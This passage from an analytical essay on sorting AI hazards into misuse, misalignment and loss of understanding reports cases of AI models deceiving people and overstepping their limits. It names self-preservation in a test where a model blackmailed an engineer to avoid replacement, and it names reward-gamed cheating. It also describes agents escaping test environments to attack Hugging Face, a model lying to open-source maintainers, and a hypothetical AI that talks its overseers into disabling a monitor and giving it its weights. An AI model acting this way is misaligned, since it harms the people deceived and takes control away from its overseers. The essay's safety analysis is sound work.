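The model's intent is harder to establish. The technical paper, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Although the maintainer would have received the same messages either way, Shah and colleagues would call the incident misalignment if the model knew the maintainer was real, and probably a mistake if it took the maintainer for part of the exercise.

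AISI could learn more by repeating the exercise on a sealed copy of the website, telling the model in half the runs that the maintainers were real people. If the lies stopped in those runs, clearer instructions would prevent some of the danger. If they continued, the model would need different training. (A model might also suspect that the people were fake whatever anyone told it, so honest behaviour in the test would be only weak reassurance.)

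The safeguard that worked was a careful maintainer at the targeted project, who rejected the code. AISI isn't aware of any real-world harm. This is encouraging, but it depended on the maintainer having time to be suspicious. A project could strengthen this defence by requiring approval from two people who know each other offline.

### An AI system that persuades its developers

The fake contributors put pressure on a stranger. An agent with more at stake inside its own developer could try the same thing on the staff who supervise it. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, argue that developers have neglected this danger because most research on AI manipulation is about misuse. Their argument has three steps:

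1. A misaligned system would probably try to manipulate staff, because people are often the weakest part of a security system.
2. It would probably succeed within a few years if companies added no defences against it.
3. Success could let it escape oversight, and a catastrophe could follow.

In one hypothetical example, an AI system first helps safety researchers, who come to trust it. It then asks for wider access to work faster. When they hesitate to switch off a monitor, it replies that "every day we delay could mean preventable suffering". Eventually they give it access to its own weights, believing this will help safety research.

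The evidence for the first step includes tests in which Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. The testers built those scenarios, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would do this in real use. For the second step, Dassanayake and colleagues pointed to models that matched people at persuasion in some settings, but thought the systems of 2025 probably couldn't carry out an advanced attack. Models have since out-argued elite debaters in experiments. Still, changing a stranger's opinion on a political issue is much easier than getting a security engineer to break a rule he could be fired for breaking.

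AISI's case makes the argument more plausible because a model tried to manipulate someone without being asked. But the attempt failed, even though the target probably had far less training in spotting manipulation than an AI company's security staff.

By the three tests, this would be misalignment that works through manipulation. Loss of understanding could make the manipulation easier. Dassanayake and colleagues note that in highly technical work, employees know less than the system, which makes deception harder to catch. A researcher who can't follow an experiment has to trust the system's account of why it needs more access.

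They use "manipulation" broadly, to include bribes, threats and even apparently sound arguments when the system uses them to sway employees towards something harmful to themselves or the company. An open bribe falls outside the narrower definition because it doesn't bypass anybody's judgement. A company would still want to prevent it, and here it matters more that the system is acting through employees than whether the act is called manipulation.

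One proposal is that companies should make an explicit argument, before using a model internally, that it can't manipulate staff, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Showing that it can't would be expensive. One suggested standard is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. To meet that standard, a company would need about 4,600 attempts at each task, even if the model never succeeded. Realistic tests need human participants, so the company might have to recruit thousands of people for every task.

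Stopping an attempt at manipulation is probably more practical. A company could monitor conversations between the model and its staff, limit what the model can show them, and train staff to recognise pressure. It could also require a second person, who hasn't been talking to the model, to approve any request to weaken a safeguard.

### A correct proof that nobody follows

Suppose a model proves a theorem about whole numbers. A proof-checking program accepts all 20,000 steps, and mathematicians agree that the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, but no one follows the proof.

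Suppose an AI model proves a theorem in steps that mathematicians can't follow. Nobody intends harm or has been misled, so this is neither misuse nor manipulation. The only hazard that might apply is a loss of understanding, and even that is doubtful, because people can check the result without following the steps. If mathematicians use the theorem only to prove other theorems, the worst consequence may be that they never learn why it is true.

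But suppose step 9,000 contains a fast method for breaking a widely used kind of encryption that protects bank payments. The theorem is still true, and the checker was right to accept it, but the banks don't know they need new encryption. If a criminal later has another model search the proof for useful methods and finds this one, the next event is misuse.

Mathematicians could ask several different models to search important proofs for methods with practical uses, and then check the few they find. This is much less work than following the whole proof, and it is best done before a criminal searches the same proofs. A search that starts after the first theft is too late to prevent it, so a condition such as the loss of human understanding deserves attention before there is an actor to blame.

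### What a wrong category costs

A hazard's label matters because safeguards can differ by category. At Google DeepMind, for example, the label can determine whether a review happens, because the misalignment rules require one before high-risk internal use and the misuse rules don't.

Manipulation falls under Google's misuse rules. If a new model reaches the manipulation threshold, those rules don't require approval for Google's own staff to use it for a few months before anyone else does. Google's background checks and access restrictions may be enough to deal with an employee who wants to do harm, but they wouldn't help much against a model that manipulates an honest employee, since she would pass her background check and be allowed to use the model.

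Google's misalignment rules might still cover a model that talks a supervisor into switching off a monitor, under their level for stealth and situational awareness. Doing this is a way around oversight, and a model that could do it would probably also know a good deal about its surroundings.

Two gaps remain. Testers who only checked whether a model could evade automatic monitors would miss one that could persuade the person who reads the alerts. The review also covers only high-risk internal uses, and Google's examples are building security infrastructure and automating AI research. An assistant that answers everyday questions might not count as high-risk, although it would talk to more employees than a model doing either of those tasks. Google could close much of the gap by treating a model that reaches the manipulation threshold as high-risk whenever it talks to staff who control monitoring,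 security or access to model weights.

Even classifying a hazard correctly wouldn't help at every stage. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another on 12 May, during a training run. Google's rules exempt "further development" from these approvals under both misuse and misalignment, so they probably wouldn't have required approval for a similar run. Google says it applies safeguards during training where appropriate, but that leaves more to its discretion.

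OpenAI's precautions before the attack show a similar weakness. The company protected the models it sold with special instructions, filters and automatic reviewers, but didn't extend all these protections to its internal tests. This arrangement makes sense if the danger comes from malicious customers, but much less if it can come from the model, because a model may be at its least restricted inside the company that built it.

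### Whether to merge the categories

If real events mix several hazards, companies might do better to stop sorting the hazards and apply the same safeguards to every powerful model. Shah and colleagues concede that their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". In their example, a misaligned system gets help from a malicious person to steal its own weights, which is both misuse and misalignment.

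Some safeguards already address more than one hazard. Protecting a model's weights stops a thief from copying them and makes it harder for the model to copy itself out. Since the attack, OpenAI has required monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The rule applies whether the danger is misuse, misalignment or something OpenAI hasn't thought of, so nobody has to choose the right category in advance.

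But other safeguards can reduce one hazard while increasing another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In the romance scam, a model trained to do exactly what its user wants is less likely to pursue some aim of its own, but it will also write better love letters for the fraudster. If the developer instead trains it to overrule users who seem untrustworthy, it will help fewer fraudsters but also overrule honest users more often.

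Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the conflict is avoidable in principle, and they recommend making models more robust, controlling them from outside and governing their use well. Until developers manage this, a single "safety" score could hide the trade-off. For example, a model might score 80 both before and after a change in training if its misalignment fell and its usefulness to criminals rose by the same amount.

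Separate tests with shared safeguards seem better than either extreme. Shah and colleagues suggest that when a case involves more than one risk area, developers should generally include the safeguards from each. A developer whose model could manipulate people would then need safeguards against fraudsters before releasing it and safeguards for employees before using it internally. This would mean more reviews, but companies could limit the extra ones to models and roles where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

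### Whether the incidents were ordinary security failures

Some people think the summer's incidents point to careless companies more than to a new kind of danger, and there is good evidence for this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents used login credentials that people had left exposed on the public internet. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This fits the argument in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter that known control methods would have been enough.

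OpenAI's finding deserves some caution because the company improved its monitors with hindsight during its investigation. The company also reports that the instructions and software around its public chatbot can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the test. If that had reduced the number of attackers by a factor of 100, about seven agents would still have joined in, and one agent that finds a way in can tell the rest.

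The incidents also differed from an ordinary security failure in that the attacker was the company's own software rather than an outsider, and some of the flaws it used were previously unknown. OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, where agents had received rewards for complicated forms of cheating. Of the test's 898 problems, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The agents kept going when they should have given up, which stronger security would not fix.

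AISI's exercise is further evidence against blaming one careless company. It took place within two weeks of the Hugging Face attack, but a different organisation ran it, and most of the unapproved actions came from another developer's model. AISI still called it "a serious security incident", according to Out-Law News, and that description is also accurate.

The sceptics are probably right about how to prevent the next attack soon, and wrong if they conclude that misalignment had nothing to do with this one. Developers should fix the safeguards first, because that is quick and will also stop attacks with other causes. They still have to find out why the model was misaligned, particularly if they plan to deploy many more like it. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

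METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that the researchers would examine whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work reliably. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower ones that would give the public basic facts sooner. A developer could repair its test environments immediately but wait for those facts before resuming the kind of training under suspicion.
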